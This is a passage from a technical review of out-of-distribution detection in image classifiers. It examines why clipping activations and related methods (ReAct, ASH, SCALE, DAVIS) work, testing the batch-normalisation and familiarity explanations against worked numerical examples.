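The normal case bears directly on the argument about skewness. In the example that Mondal and colleagues compute, both distributions are symmetric and have the same standard deviation of 0.5. Only their means differ, at −0.5 for ID and 0.5 for OOD. Clipping emerges from this without positive skew and without a larger spread. The good performance of clipping is therefore weak evidence that OOD activations have either property. (This example does need a higher OOD mean, which is not what Guan and colleagues measured on ImageNet.)

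Mondal and colleagues suggest that ReAct implicitly assumes normally distributed OOD activations and a strong penalty, while VRA and ASH assume heavier tails. Their calculation matches these methods only in shape. All three distributions can produce clipping, so we cannot infer the distribution of the data from a rule's success. The calculation also treats units as independent and edits each one in the same way. It can explain why ASH deletes small values, but not a multiplier like that of ASH-S, which depends on all of an image's activations.

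Their own shaping rule has three straight segments and seven adjustable parameters, which is enough to approximate the best edit in each of the three cases. They choose the parameters by maximising AUROC on a validation set that includes OOD images, and report that the rule ranks among the top three of 21 methods on every dataset and architecture they tested. That supports using a flexible rule, but the tuning requires some knowledge of what OOD inputs look like. If the best edit changes with the OOD distribution, as their calculations indicate, no fixed range of activation values can contain the signal for every kind of OOD image.

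## Why unfamiliar inputs might produce this pattern

In *ReAct*, Sun and colleagues base their theory on skewed OOD activations without explaining the skew. Later in the paper, they suggest batch normalisation as a cause, since it rescales every image with statistics from the training set. Recomputing those statistics on OOD images removes the pattern, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, and networks without batch normalisation also show the pattern.

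### Stored statistics

During training, batch normalisation computes the mean and variance of each channel over the images and positions in the current batch, and keeps running averages of both. After training, the network uses the stored averages, so that its output for one image does not depend on which other images arrive with it. For a channel with stored mean m and stored variance v, a value z becomes:

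γ(z − m)/√(v + η) + β

The network learns the scale γ and the offset β, and η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a channel has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05 on the training images, with γ = 1 and β = 0. A training value of 0.25 becomes 1. On some OOD dataset, the same channel has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Normalizing an OOD value of 0.5 with the training statistics gives (0.5 − 0.2)/0.05 = 6, whereas the OOD dataset's own statistics would give (0.5 − 0.4)/0.1 = 1.

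After normalisation with the stored statistics, this channel has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation (its within-unit spread) of 2 over the whole OOD dataset, compared with 0 and 1 on the training images. If other channels shift by different amounts, the across-unit spread grows too.

Batch normalisation multiplies such shifts by γ/√(v + η), which is 20 in the example. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that this factor averages about 23.3 over the 2,048 channels in the last batch normalisation layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50. At that average, a difference of 0.05 between a channel's ID and OOD means becomes about 1.2.

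This factor also multiplies the variation among ID values, so the OOD shift is no larger relative to that variation than it was before. The number is therefore not strong support for the batch normalisation account. Lee and colleagues also report that the factors have a standard deviation of only 5.7% of their mean. At this layer, then, batch normalisation multiplies every channel's shift by nearly the same number. That cannot make a few units stand out, so the shifts must already be uneven before normalisation.

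The value of 6 can also be read as a sign that the activation really is unusual for that channel, since it lies six standard deviations above the training mean. BATS, the clipping method from *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features*, relies on the stored statistics for this reason, whereas Sun and colleagues call them "mismatched".

### Recomputing the statistics on OOD images

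To test their explanation, Sun and colleagues replaced the stored statistics with ones computed on a batch of OOD images. On iNaturalist, the peaks disappeared. The unit means and the within-unit spread became nearly constant from unit to unit, as they are for ImageNet. The energy score also separated the two groups much better:

| OOD set | AUROC, stored statistics | AUROC, stored statistics and clipping | AUROC, OOD batch statistics |
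|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 89.95% | 96.22% | 99.59% |
| SUN | 85.89% | 94.20% | 99.09% |
| Places | 82.86% | 91.58% | 98.32% |
| Textures | 85.99% | 89.80% | 91.43% |

(In the original table, the SUN and Places columns appear to be swapped, because the values with stored statistics match the other dataset in the paper's main results. The order here assumes that the last column needs the same correction.)

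On each dataset, ReAct's clipping achieves between 56% and 70% of the improvement gained by recomputing the statistics. Sun and colleagues call the recomputed version an oracle and treat it as an upper bound for ReAct. They conclude that mismatched statistics are "one of the fundamental causes" of overconfidence on OOD data.

The flattening is weak evidence for that, because it follows almost automatically from the formula. Normalising a batch by its own statistics gives every channel a mean of β and a standard deviation of |γ|, the same values as for the training images, whatever caused the channel to shift. (The match is not exact in the penultimate layer, because ResNet-50 adds the output of an earlier block before the last ReLU.) The improvement in AUROC does not follow automatically, so it is more informative, but it relies on information that a real detector would not have.

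### What the oracle knows

The oracle requires a batch made up entirely of OOD images. It uses the stored statistics for ID images and different ones for OOD images, so the experimenter must separate the two groups before the network computes any scores. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that having such a batch is an unrealistic assumption.

A mixed batch would work less well. In the example, if half the batch is ID and half OOD, the channel's mean over the batch is 0.3 and its standard deviation is 0.127, so the OOD value of 0.5 becomes 1.57. If only a tenth of the batch is OOD, the same value becomes 3.38, because the statistics are again close to those of the ID images. With a single image, the statistics can only be computed over its own positions. Normalising by them sets every channel's average to β for every image, which erases the differences between channels that the classifier relies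 on.

The performance of DART, a detector by Lee and colleagues, depends heavily on the mix of ID and OOD images in each batch. DART uses unlabelled mixed batches to estimate one average activation vector for ID images and another for OOD images, then scores each image by its distance to the two. With ResNet-50, ImageNet as the ID data and iNaturalist as the OOD data, its AUROC is 96.46% when half of each batch is ID, but 70.31% when 90% is. Starting with five balanced batches and updating the averages more slowly raises the AUROC in the 90% case to 96.21%.

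Song, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, had already used batch statistics this way with generative models, which estimate how probable an image is. They measured the result in bits per dimension, where a higher number means a less probable image. A model trained on CIFAR-10 gave these values:

| Images | Stored statistics | Statistics of the test batch |
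|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.48 | 3.51 |
| SVHN | 2.44 | 11.10 |

With stored statistics, the model assigned higher probability to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of image it was trained on. Switching to the batch's own statistics greatly lowered the probability of the house numbers but barely changed the CIFAR-10 result. Song and colleagues point out that when the batch's statistics are used, each image's score depends on the other images in its batch.

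The CIFAR-10 control shows that recomputation does not lower the scores of every batch. But the CIFAR-10 test images cover all ten classes, and a batch of one familiar class might behave differently. Suppose the channel in the example responds to wheels, with a mean of 0.2 over all training images and 0.4 over photographs of trucks. A truck photograph with a value of 0.5 is normalized to 6 with stored statistics and to 1 with statistics from a batch of trucks. The arithmetic is the same as for the OOD images, but here the 6 is correct evidence for "truck", and recomputation removes it.

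Recomputation subtracts whatever the images in a batch have in common, whether or not it is familiar. The iNaturalist test images have a lot in common because they all show plants, while Textures covers 47 kinds of pattern. This difference could explain why the oracle reaches 99.59% on iNaturalist but only 91.43% on Textures, although the two sets also differ in other ways. Running the oracle on a single ImageNet class would show how much of its success comes from batches of similar images, but Sun and colleagues report no such test.

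### Networks without batch normalisation

If stored statistics were necessary for the pattern, networks without them should not show it. Sun and colleagues therefore examined two other kinds of network:

- Weight normalisation writes each weight vector as a length times a direction and learns the two separately.
- Group normalisation divides the channels into groups and rescales each group by the mean and variance of its values on the current image. It needs neither a batch nor stored statistics.

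As mentioned earlier, they report the pattern in both. They also measured the effect of clipping, averaged over the four OOD sets:

| Normalisation | FPR95 without clipping | FPR95 with clipping | AUROC without clipping | AUROC with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 58.41% | 31.43% | 86.17% | 92.95% |
| Weight | 50.34% | 26.80% | 87.62% | 93.76% |
| Group | 66.28% | 51.58% | 85.38% | 87.48% |

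With weight normalisation, clipping removes 47% of the false positives measured by FPR95, almost the same share as with batch normalisation. With group normalisation, it removes only 22%, and AUROC on Textures falls slightly.

The pattern does not require batch normalisation, since it also appears in a network without it. The evidence for this is one plot and one remark about unit activations, supported by the results of clipping, but it is hard to see how stored statistics could be responsible in a network that has none. Sun and colleagues say that all these networks adapt to in-distribution data during training, which leads to abnormal activations on other data. This explanation is broader than batch normalisation but vaguer, because it does not predict which units will respond strongly.

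Batch normalisation is not sufficient to produce this pattern either. ResNet-50 applies it with stored statistics at every depth, yet the ID and OOD activations look much more alike in the first three groups of layers than in the last. Stored statistics produce large values only in channels whose inputs have shifted. Xu and colleagues found that clipping worsened FPR95 in a VGG-16 with batch normalisation, which suggests the same conclusion, although they did not measure the network's unit means.

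Batch normalisation may still contribute, though it could explain the flat line for ImageNet better than the peaks for iNaturalist. On the training data, it gives each channel a mean of β and a standard deviation of |γ| before ReLU. If those learned values are similar across channels, the unit means will be similar too, and any channel whose mean shifts on other data will be easy to see.

### Why the peaks point upwards

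The batch normalisation formula treats increases and decreases alike, so it cannot explain a positive skew by itself. ReLU can, because it removes most of a downward shift and keeps an upward one, as in the earlier example with three centres.

But balanced shifts also raise the average activation over all units. Suppose three channels have normalised means of −2, 0 and 2 on OOD images and 0 on ID images, with values normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. After ReLU, their average activation is 0.81 on OOD images and 0.40 on ID images. Guan and colleagues found that the average tends to be lower on OOD images, so most channels must shift downwards, as nine of the ten units did in the earlier example.

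A cause of this pattern should make most units respond a little less to OOD images than to ID images, and a few respond much more.

### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks become arbitrarily confident on inputs far enough from the training data in almost any direction. This result is sometimes offered as an explanation of high activations.

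Their proof uses the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise affine. It divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are f(x) = Vx + a, for a fixed matrix V and vector a. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Since there are finitely many regions and each is convex, αx eventually enters one that it never leaves.
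2. In that region, the logit of class k is αV_k x + a_k, where V_k is row k of V. It changes in proportion to α, apart from the constant.
3. If no two rows of V are identical, then for almost every x one class has the largest slope V_k x. Its lead over the other classes grows without limit, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

If two classes have logits 3α and 2α, the higher probability is 73.1% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 5 and 99.995% at α = 10. Hein and colleagues consider the condition on the rows very weak for a normally trained network.

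The result is about confidence, but it also bears on the penultimate layer, because the final layer is linear and its logits can grow without limit only if some penultimate activations do. In the last region, each activation changes linearly with α, so the variance across units for a single input grows roughly as α² unless all units have the same slope. The skewness across units approaches the skewness of those slopes, which the theorem does not determine.

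The proof concerns inputs scaled up without limit, but scaling up a photograph makes its pixels brighter, and pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues note that images lie in the range from 0 to 1, so the theorem "does not directly apply" to them. A photograph of a cactus is unfamiliar because of what it shows, and its pixel values lie in the same range as those of a dog photograph. Changing a picture from a dog to a cactus also does not follow the straight line that the proof considers.

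The network with group normalisation is another problem for this explanation. When a layer rescales n values by their own mean and standard deviation, none of them can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from the mean. If such a layer follows every convolution, the logits are bounded no matter how far away the input is, so the theorem cannot hold. Sun and colleagues still report the pattern in their group-normalised network, so it does not require unlimited growth.

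A training experiment in the same paper may be more relevant to photographs than the theorem. Hein and colleagues made half of their noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and half from random values, then smoothed them all. They trained classifiers to give low confidence on these images and on the nearby variations that the classifiers were most confident about. Confidence fell on noise and on images from unrelated classification tasks. This suggests that ordinary training leaves the response to unfamiliar images largely unconstrained, and that even crude examples help constrain it. The experiment measured only confidence, so it does not show whether the unit means became more even.

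### Units that respond to shared features

Another explanation is that units respond to particular features, as in the foliage example. A plant photograph should strongly activate units for petals and leaves, but activate units for fur, wheels or windows less than ImageNet photographs do on average. This gives a few units high means and many units slightly low ones, which matches the pattern.

This explanation also agrees with most of the other results. If it is right, the peaks should appear late in the network and with any kind of normalisation. Recomputing the normalisation statistics on a batch of plant images should remove the peaks, because the shared response to leaves becomes part of the mean that the network subtracts. The strong response would then be a normal reaction to a real leaf, and the mistake would be treating the leaf as enough evidence for a class.

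An explanation based on leaves fits Gaussian noise less well, because noise contains no leaves but produces the same pattern. Some late units may respond to fine-grained texture, but that is a guess made to fit the result. Mismatched image statistics explain the noise result more easily, since the pixel-to-pixel variation in noise is unlike that of any photograph and could shift channel activations from the first layer onwards.

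A narrow OOD dataset may not consistently activate the same units, which complicates the simplest version of the idea. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) tested images of rangoli (a South Asian decorative art made of geometric and floral patterns) and microscopy images, two visually coherent subjects that are not ImageNet classes. Images of cats, dogs or cars produced a stable activation pattern within each class, but the rangoli and microscopy images did not, and the networks assigned them to many unrelated ImageNet classes.

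If activations differ that much from image to image, averaging over the dataset should smooth out many of the peaks. A few units could still respond to every rangoli while the others vary, since the study measured divergence between whole activation patterns for images of the same subject, not the consistency of individual units. Each unit's mean activation for these two subjects would show whether that happens. The finding makes it risky to assume that images of a subject produce similar activations because they look similar to people.

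A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that isolates a cause of the skewed unit means. Lee and colleagues identify units whose ID and OOD activations differ strongly and describe how batch normalisation magnifies the differences, but they do not test why the activations differ. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes stored statistics that do not match even the network's own training data, and uses fine-tuning to update them. It does not establish whether the mismatch makes a few units peak.

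Researchers could test the feature explanation directly on the units that peak on iNaturalist. They could check whether ImageNet photographs with leaves activate these units just as strongly, and whether covering the leaves in an iNaturalist photograph removes the peak. If both held, the peaks would be ordinary responses to familiar parts. If the units responded much more strongly to iNaturalist leaves than to ImageNet leaves, shared content could not explain the difference.

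## The opposite finding: weaker and flatter activations on unfamiliar inputs

If the peaks on iNaturalist come from leaves and petals that the network has learned to detect, the same photographs should lack many other features it has learned. Consistent with this, several research groups have found that OOD images activate a network more weakly than ID images and produce flatter activation maps before pooling.

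Training gives a reason to expect this. Reducing the loss on a training image requires moving its penultimate activations roughly in the direction w_y − Σ_k p_k w_k, where w_k holds the weights of class k, p_k is the softmax probability of that class and y is the correct class. If the earlier classifier with three hidden units still gives cat, dog and truck equal probabilities, the direction for a photograph of a cat is the cat weights (2, −1, 1) minus the average weights (0.83, 1, 1), or (1.17, −2, 0). The first unit should respond more to cats and the second less. The third has the same weight for every class, so changing its activation does not affect the loss.

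Training repeats this for every familiar class but no unfamiliar one. Familiar images therefore strongly activate the units that support their class, while an unfamiliar image activates those units only through features it shares with familiar images. OOD images should therefore match the weights of any class more weakly, but some units may still respond strongly because an unfamiliar object can have familiar parts.

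### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, used this idea to explain how a simple detector works that rejects an image if its largest logit is low. They argue that it works mainly because unfamiliar objects lack features the network has learned, and hardly at all because the network responds to something new.

Part of their evidence concerns the norm of the activation vector, √(Σ h_i²). They cite a 2021 experiment in which Vaze and colleagues trained a VGG network on six CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten. The norm was much smaller for images of the four held-out classes. Tack and colleagues had found the same in 2020 with a ResNet-18 trained without class labels, so labelled training cannot be the only cause.

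For d units, the squared norm divided by d equals the squared average activation plus the single-input spread. Every image in the invented four-unit table has an average activation of 2, but the norm is √40 ≈ 6.3 for each ID image and √30 ≈ 5.5 for each OOD image because the OOD activations are more even. A smaller norm can therefore mean a weaker response, a more even one, or both.

To see where the difference comes from, Dietterich and Guyer counted how many activations exceed a threshold on an average image, again with six known CIFAR-10 classes and four held-out ones. About 10 activations exceed 1 on known classes, compared with about 6 on held-out classes. Known classes have more activations above the threshold at every setting except the very lowest.

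This result is the opposite of what one would expect if OOD images produced extreme activations. It may not carry over to ImageNet and iNaturalist, because the held-out CIFAR-10 classes, like the known ones, consist of small pictures of animals and vehicles.

### Blurring the object

The hypothesis also says which features should be missing: those that describe the object, not its background. Dietterich and Guyer tested this with PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. They trained a network on eight classes, including dogs, boats and trains, with extra images from ImageNet, and kept seven classes as unfamiliar. The test went as follows:

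1. Blur the object in each known-class photograph, leave the background sharp, and record how much each unit's activation drops.
2. Average the drop for each unit and class. If it is above 0.02, the unit is a "presence" feature for that class. If it is below −0.02, so that blurring raises the activation, the unit is an "absence" feature.
3. Multiply each activation by its weight to get the unit's contribution to a logit.
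4. For an OOD image, subtract each contribution from the unit's average contribution on known images. The result is that unit's shortfall.

For the OOD image with the lowest maximum logit, the shortfalls were:

| Type of unit | Sign of weight | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | positive | 6.232 |
| Absence | negative | 1.114 |
| Presence | negative | 0.130 |
| Absence | positive | 0.050 |

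Presence features with positive weights account for 83% of the total shortfall. This image was bound to show some shortfall because it had the lowest maximum logit of all. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from units tied to the object, which supports the hypothesis because it could have come from other units. Across all 857 OOD images, the same type of unit explains virtually all the variation in the maximum logit.

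For the OOD images with the highest maximum logits, which a detector wrongly accepts, the shortfall of these units becomes negative, so they contribute more than they do on an average familiar image. This result looks more like that of *ReAct*. Absent features can thus explain why most OOD images score low, and strong activation of familiar features explains why some score high. The analysis does not show whether the extra contribution comes from a few extreme units or many moderately active ones.

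### Activation maps before pooling

*DAVIS* makes the most general case for weaker activations. For each channel, it computes the mean μ(x), the spatial standard deviation σ(x) and the maximum m(x) of the activation map. It first observes that all three are higher on average for ID images. The paper writes this as inequalities between vectors, which would have to hold in every channel, but the text limits the claim to most channels.

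The channel-by-channel evidence comes from the comparison of ImageNet with Textures described earlier and a second comparison, of CIFAR-10 with Textures, using a ResNet-18. According to the paper's statistical appendix, the trend holds for other networks and datasets, but the appendix has no channel-by-channel plots for them. An EfficientNet-B0 in the paper is a partial exception, because its channel means separate ImageNet from Textures poorly while the other two statistics separate them clearly.

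The method replaces the pooled activation of each channel either by m(x) or by μ(x) + γσ(x), where γ sets how much the spatial spread counts. The original final layer then computes the logits. A lemma, stated for γ = 1, says that the new feature has at least as large a gap between its ID and OOD averages as the mean alone. The proof is one line:

(gap in μ + σ) − (gap in μ) = gap in σ ≥ 0

The lemma's last step is the observation about standard deviations, so the lemma restates the measurement. Suppose an ID image gives the activation map 0, 1, 0, 7 and an OOD image gives 1, 2, 1, 2. The means are 2 and 1.5, and the standard deviations are 2.92 and 0.5. The gap between the two images is 0.5 for the mean, 2.92 for the mean plus the standard deviation, and 5 for the maximum.

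A larger gap does not guarantee better detection, because using the maximum instead of the mean also changes the scale of the feature. If the OOD map were 0, 0.5, 0, 3.5, every value would be half the corresponding ID value. The gap would be 1 for the mean and 3.5 for the maximum, even though both had halved. *DAVIS* also reports larger gaps for maxima than for means, and some of that difference must come from maxima being larger numbers.

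A theorem then extends the larger gap to the logits. Like Remark 2 in *ReAct*, it assumes that each class's weights have a non-negative sum, and its proof uses the same gain for every unit. The objections to Remark 2 also apply here.

The detection results are better evidence than the theorem. The table gives average FPR95 over five OOD sets for ImageNet and six for CIFAR:

| Network and ID data | Existing method | Alone | With μ + γσ | With m |
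|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | SCALE | 24.76% | 22.80% | 25.12% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | DICE | 30.92% | 13.49% | 10.46% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | DICE | 56.90% | 36.19% | 33.38% |
| DenseNet-101, CIFAR-10 | DICE | 14.51% | 8.32% | 8.33% |

On CIFAR the improvement is large, even compared with SCALE (21.74%), the strongest existing method for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With the ResNet-50 on ImageNet it is only two points, and the maximum makes detection slightly worse. The biggest gain there is on Textures, the only ImageNet dataset with a channel-by-channel plot, where FPR95 falls from 14.56% to 10.59%. On Places it falls by less than one point.

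Replacing the maximum and standard deviation of each map with its median or entropy often gave an FPR95 above 95%, which is worse than chance. That would make sense if OOD maps are flatter, since a flat map has higher entropy than a peaked one and, for the same mean, usually a higher median.

### Peaks at equal means

The *DAVIS* measurements don't separate weaker activations from flatter ones, because a weaker map also has a lower maximum and standard deviation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates the two by comparing maps with the same mean. In a DenseNet, CIFAR-10 images had clearly higher maxima than Textures images at equal channel means. The paper plots this for one channel and reports the same pattern in most of the others. In one pair, the ID and OOD maps both have a mean of 1.15, so average pooling gives them the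 same value.

This is evidence that the maps are flatter as well as weaker. Wan and colleagues propose that a channel detects a pattern that occupies part of the picture. If the pattern is present, a few positions respond strongly; otherwise, the channel produces weak noise over the whole map. They cite *ReAct* for this noise, although *ReAct* describes unusually high unit averages on OOD images.

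Their score for an image is the average over channels of (maximum/mean)², with a small constant added to the mean to avoid division by zero. Ignoring that constant, a map with values 0, 1, 0, 7 contributes (7/2)² = 12.25, and a map of 2 everywhere contributes 1. Doubling every value in a map doesn't change its contribution, so the score depends only on the relative sizes of the values within each map.

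The score barely depends on activation strength, which is also its weakness. A channel with 49 positions, of which only one is active, contributes about 49² = 2,401 whether that activation is 5 or 0.05, so noise at a single position can count as much as a clear detection. Wan and colleagues combine the score with the energy score, which does depend on strength, in a weighted product. They choose the weight on artificially corrupted ID images and report that the combined score reduces FPR95 from 15.05% to 7.79% on CIFAR-10, from 41.40% to 25.71% on CIFAR-100 and from 35.66% to 29.86% on ImageNet.

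Activation maps can be flat even when the unit means have large peaks. For a channel with mean m over 49 positions, the spatial standard deviation can be anywhere from 0 to 6.9m. For example, one unit may average 1.8 on OOD images because it responds mildly across the whole image, while another averages 0.5 on ID images because it responds strongly in one corner.

### Core features of the predicted class

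In *Sparsity as a Key* (April 2026), Oh, Shin and Kim compared OOD images with members of the class that the network wrongly assigns them to. They used a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, which summarises an image in 768 numbers. A single number often mixes several visual concepts, so they trained a sparse autoencoder on ImageNet to separate the concepts. This small network rewrites the summary as 7,680 features, of which only the 128 strongest stay active for any image.

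They averaged these features over the training images of each class and called the most active ones the class's core features. Different classes share almost no core features. OOD images activate the core features of the class the network predicts for them and barely activate those of other classes. On iNaturalist, for example, plants that the network labels as "plant pot" activate the core features of plant pots, but less strongly than real plant pots do. The same holds for images from NINCO, OpenImage-O and Textures.

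This fits the argument from training and is compatible with high unit means on OOD data, because the two comparisons have different baselines. Suppose a unit has an activation of 4 on plant pots and 0.1 on everything else. Plant pots make up one thousandth of ImageNet, so the unit's mean there is 0.104. If a fifth of iNaturalist photographs look enough like plant pots to activate the unit at 3, and the rest activate it at 0.1, its mean on iNaturalist is 0.68. That is more than six times its ImageNet mean, even though no iNaturalist photograph activates the unit as strongly as a real plant pot does. In this invented example, as in the foliage example, narrow content alone raises the mean.

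Oh and colleagues also describe the OOD response as flatter. They sort the features by their average strength for an ID class and find that activations drop sharply for images of that class but more gradually for OOD images. Guglielmo and Masana's ranked activation profile instead sorts each image's activations by size. Suppose a class profile is 6, 2, 1, 0 and an OOD image has activations 1, 6, 0, 2 on the same features. The image's activations look diffuse in the class's order, but sorted by size they are 6, 2, 1, 0, as peaked as the class profile. "Flatter" in Oh and colleagues' sense therefore means that the strong activations fall on features other than the class's strongest ones, or on different features from one image to the next.

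The autoencoder was trained only on ImageNet, so it may represent unfamiliar summaries badly, and the weaker response could come partly from the autoencoder rather than the transformer. Comparing OOD images with ImageNet photographs that the network mislabels as plant pots would show how much of the weakness comes from a wrong label and how much from an unfamiliar image.

Whatever its cause, the mismatch helps detection. Oh and colleagues score an image by taking the strongest 15% of features for the predicted class, rescaling the image's activations on them to sum to 1, which removes overall strength, and measuring their Kullback-Leibler divergence from the class profile. With ViT-B/16, the score has an average FPR95 of 40.96% on the OpenOOD sets for ImageNet, the lowest of 13 methods, and an AUROC of 87.26%, the second highest.

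### SCALE and the ratio of mean to spread

The clearest link between the two views comes from the theory behind SCALE, the method that multiplies all of an image's activations by exp(s₁/s₂). Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, make two assumptions. (They are not the group behind VRA.)

- The activations of ID and OOD images follow rectified Gaussians, and both the mean μ and the standard deviation σ before ReLU may differ between the two groups.
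- The ratio μ/σ is higher for ID images.

They support the second assumption with the familiar idea that networks respond more strongly to images like those they were trained on. But they assume a higher ratio, which could come from a lower σ as well as a higher μ. Here σ is measured over all activations pooled together, as in the model in *ReAct*.

The proposition behind SCALE is that if μ/σ is higher for ID images than for OOD images, then for some range of percentiles p, the activations above the p-th percentile make up a smaller share of an image's total activation on ID images than on OOD images. The multiplier exp(s₁/s₂) grows as that share shrinks, so SCALE raises ID scores more than OOD scores.

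The published proof drops one term and approximates another, but a direct calculation gives a stronger result. Write g for μ/σ and z for the p-th percentile of a standard normal distribution. If the cutoff μ + σz is positive, the share is:

Share = [(1 − p)g + φ(z)] / [gΦ(g) + φ(g)]

The derivative with respect to g is negative when φ(z)/(1 − p) exceeds φ(g)/Φ(g). These are the values at z and −g of the same increasing function, the normal density at a point divided by the probability above it. The condition therefore holds whenever z is greater than −g, that is, whenever the cutoff is positive. So the share falls as μ/σ rises for every positive cutoff, and the derivation uses no approximation.

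When μ/σ falls from 1 to 0.5, the share of the total held by the top 15% of activations rises from 35% to 44%, and the multiplier falls from about 16.9 to about 9.6.

Xu, Chen and colleagues found that detection gets worse if p rises beyond 85%. They attribute this to φ(z)/(1 − p), which they say starts to fall at high percentiles. That cannot be right, because the quantity is 1.55 at the 85th percentile, 1.75 at the 90th and 2.06 at the 95th, and it keeps rising. Their other suggestion, that too few activations remain above the cutoff for a stable estimate, is more plausible.

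The Gaussian assumption has weaker support than they claim. They ran a chi-square test on each image and considered the assumption reasonable because the average p-value exceeded 0.05 on every dataset. If the activations were Gaussian, the p-values would average about 0.5. The actual averages are 0.296 for ImageNet, 0.099 for Textures and 0.083 for iNaturalist, so the fit is worst on two datasets for which Sun and colleagues reported a skew.

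### How SCALE's assumptions compare with ReAct's

In *ReAct*'s model, OOD activations have the same mode as ID activations but a larger spread and a positive skew. With the paper's illustrative values and no skew, μ/σ is 1 for ID and 0.5 for OOD, as in the example above, so this version of the model satisfies SCALE's condition. With *ReAct*'s skew of ε = −0.4 for OOD, the top 15% of OOD activations make up 37% of their total, still more than the 35% for ID.

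The theories behind SCALE and ReAct can conflict when OOD activations have both a lower mean and a smaller spread than ID activations. Suppose ID activations have μ = 0.6 and σ = 0.5, while OOD activations have μ = 0.3 and σ = 0.4. The ratios μ/σ are 1.2 and 0.75, so SCALE should help. But clipping at 1 lowers ID activations by 0.060 on average and OOD activations by only 0.006, which is the opposite of Remark 1 in *ReAct*.

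Measurements on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 suggest that activations are more concentrated on OOD images. Xu, Chen and colleagues plotted s₁/s₂ for ImageNet and iNaturalist and found two clearly separate histograms, with higher values for ImageNet. The largest activations therefore hold a larger share of the total on iNaturalist's plant photographs. Because the ratio is computed separately for each image, this difference cannot be a by-product of averaging over similar pictures. Guglielmo and Masana also found stronger top activations and weaker low ones on OOD images in the same setting.

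Although the theory starts from stronger responses to familiar images, it predicts that OOD images depend more on a few units. In this network, the response to a single OOD image is less flat across units than the response to a familiar image.

Xu, Chen and colleagues also conclude that deleting small activations harms detection, and report that AUROC falls steadily as they delete more. But Djurisic and colleagues measured an improvement after deleting 60% of activations. SCALE and ASH-S differ only in whether they delete small values. SCALE has the higher AUROC on SSB-hard (77.35% against 74.72%), but ASH-S is slightly higher on Textures (97.87% against 97.63%). The proposition alone does not settle the matter, because it relies on Remark 2 to get from activations to scores.

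### The findings by statistic

| Source | Statistic | Setting | Higher on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | across-unit spread | ResNet-50, ImageNet and iNaturalist | OOD |
| *DAVIS* | unit mean, unit by unit | ResNet-50, ImageNet and Textures | ID, in most units |
| *DAVIS* | spatial spread and maximum | ResNet-50, ImageNet and Textures | ID, in most channels |
| Wan and colleagues | spatial maximum at equal mean | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 and Textures | ID |
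| Oh and colleagues | strength of the predicted class's core features | ViT-B/16, ImageNet and four OOD sets | ID |
| Xu, Chen and colleagues | share held by one image's largest activations | ResNet-50, ImageNet and iNaturalist | OOD |
| Guglielmo and Masana | one image's top-ranked activations | ResNet-50, ImageNet and five OOD sets | OOD |
| Dietterich and Guyer | number of high activations in one image | six CIFAR-10 classes and the other four | ID |
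| Vaze and colleagues | norm of one image's activations | VGG, same CIFAR-10 split | ID |

Most of these results can be true at once, as a hypothetical network with five units shows. Each ID image produces the activations 2, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which rotate across the units from image to image so that every unit takes each value equally often. Each OOD image produces 2.2 on the first unit, while the values 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 rotate across the other four.

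| | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Unit means | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.2, 0.375, 0.375, 0.375, 0.375 |
| Across-unit spread | 0 | 0.53 |
| Average activation | 1 | 0.74 |
| Largest activation in each image | 2 | 2.2 |
| Share held by the largest activation | 40% | 59% |
| Norm | 2.55 | 2.34 |

Four of the five units respond more weakly to OOD images, and the average activation and the norm are also lower. But the OOD unit means have a sharp peak, and each OOD image's top activation is stronger and makes up a larger share of its total. If the 2.2 comes from an even map and the 2 from a map with one bright spot, the OOD images also have flatter maps. Someone could cite this network for either view, depending on which row they report.

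The vector inequality in *DAVIS* literally requires every unit to have a lower mean on OOD images than on in-distribution ones. For the same network and data, that would rule out the OOD peaks that Sun and colleagues plotted above the flat ImageNet line. Those peaks are compatible only with the weaker claim that most units have lower means.

The squared norm of an image's activations depends only on their average and their single-input spread, and it increases with both. So if OOD images have smaller norms than ID images in some network, they cannot have both a larger average activation and a larger single-input spread.

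*DAVIS* describes OOD images as producing "weaker, more uniform activations". This agrees with the other measurements if it refers to positions within a channel, but if it refers to the units of one image, it would contradict the concentration that Xu, Chen and colleagues measured on ImageNet with the same kind of network.

Guglielmo and Masana found strong top activations on OOD images, while Dietterich and Guyer found low counts of high activations. These two findings are the hardest to reconcile. Both describe single images after pooling, so a difference in statistics cannot explain the gap, and an image with stronger top activations should normally have more activations above a high threshold. But the first finding comes from a network trained on ImageNet and the second from one trained on CIFAR-10, where Guglielmo and Masana also found weaker top activations on OOD images. The disagreement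 comes from the different networks and datasets, and both measurements may be correct.

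## Datasets and architectures where the pattern holds or fails

Guglielmo and Masana provide the most direct test of how far the pattern extends, because they computed the same statistic, the ranked activation profile, for several networks. In their ImageNet ResNet-50, OOD images have stronger top activations and weaker low ones than ID images, while their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 shows the reverse. A typical OOD image therefore has less even activations than a typical ID image in the ImageNet network, but more even ones in the CIFAR-10 network.

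### The same OOD images in two networks
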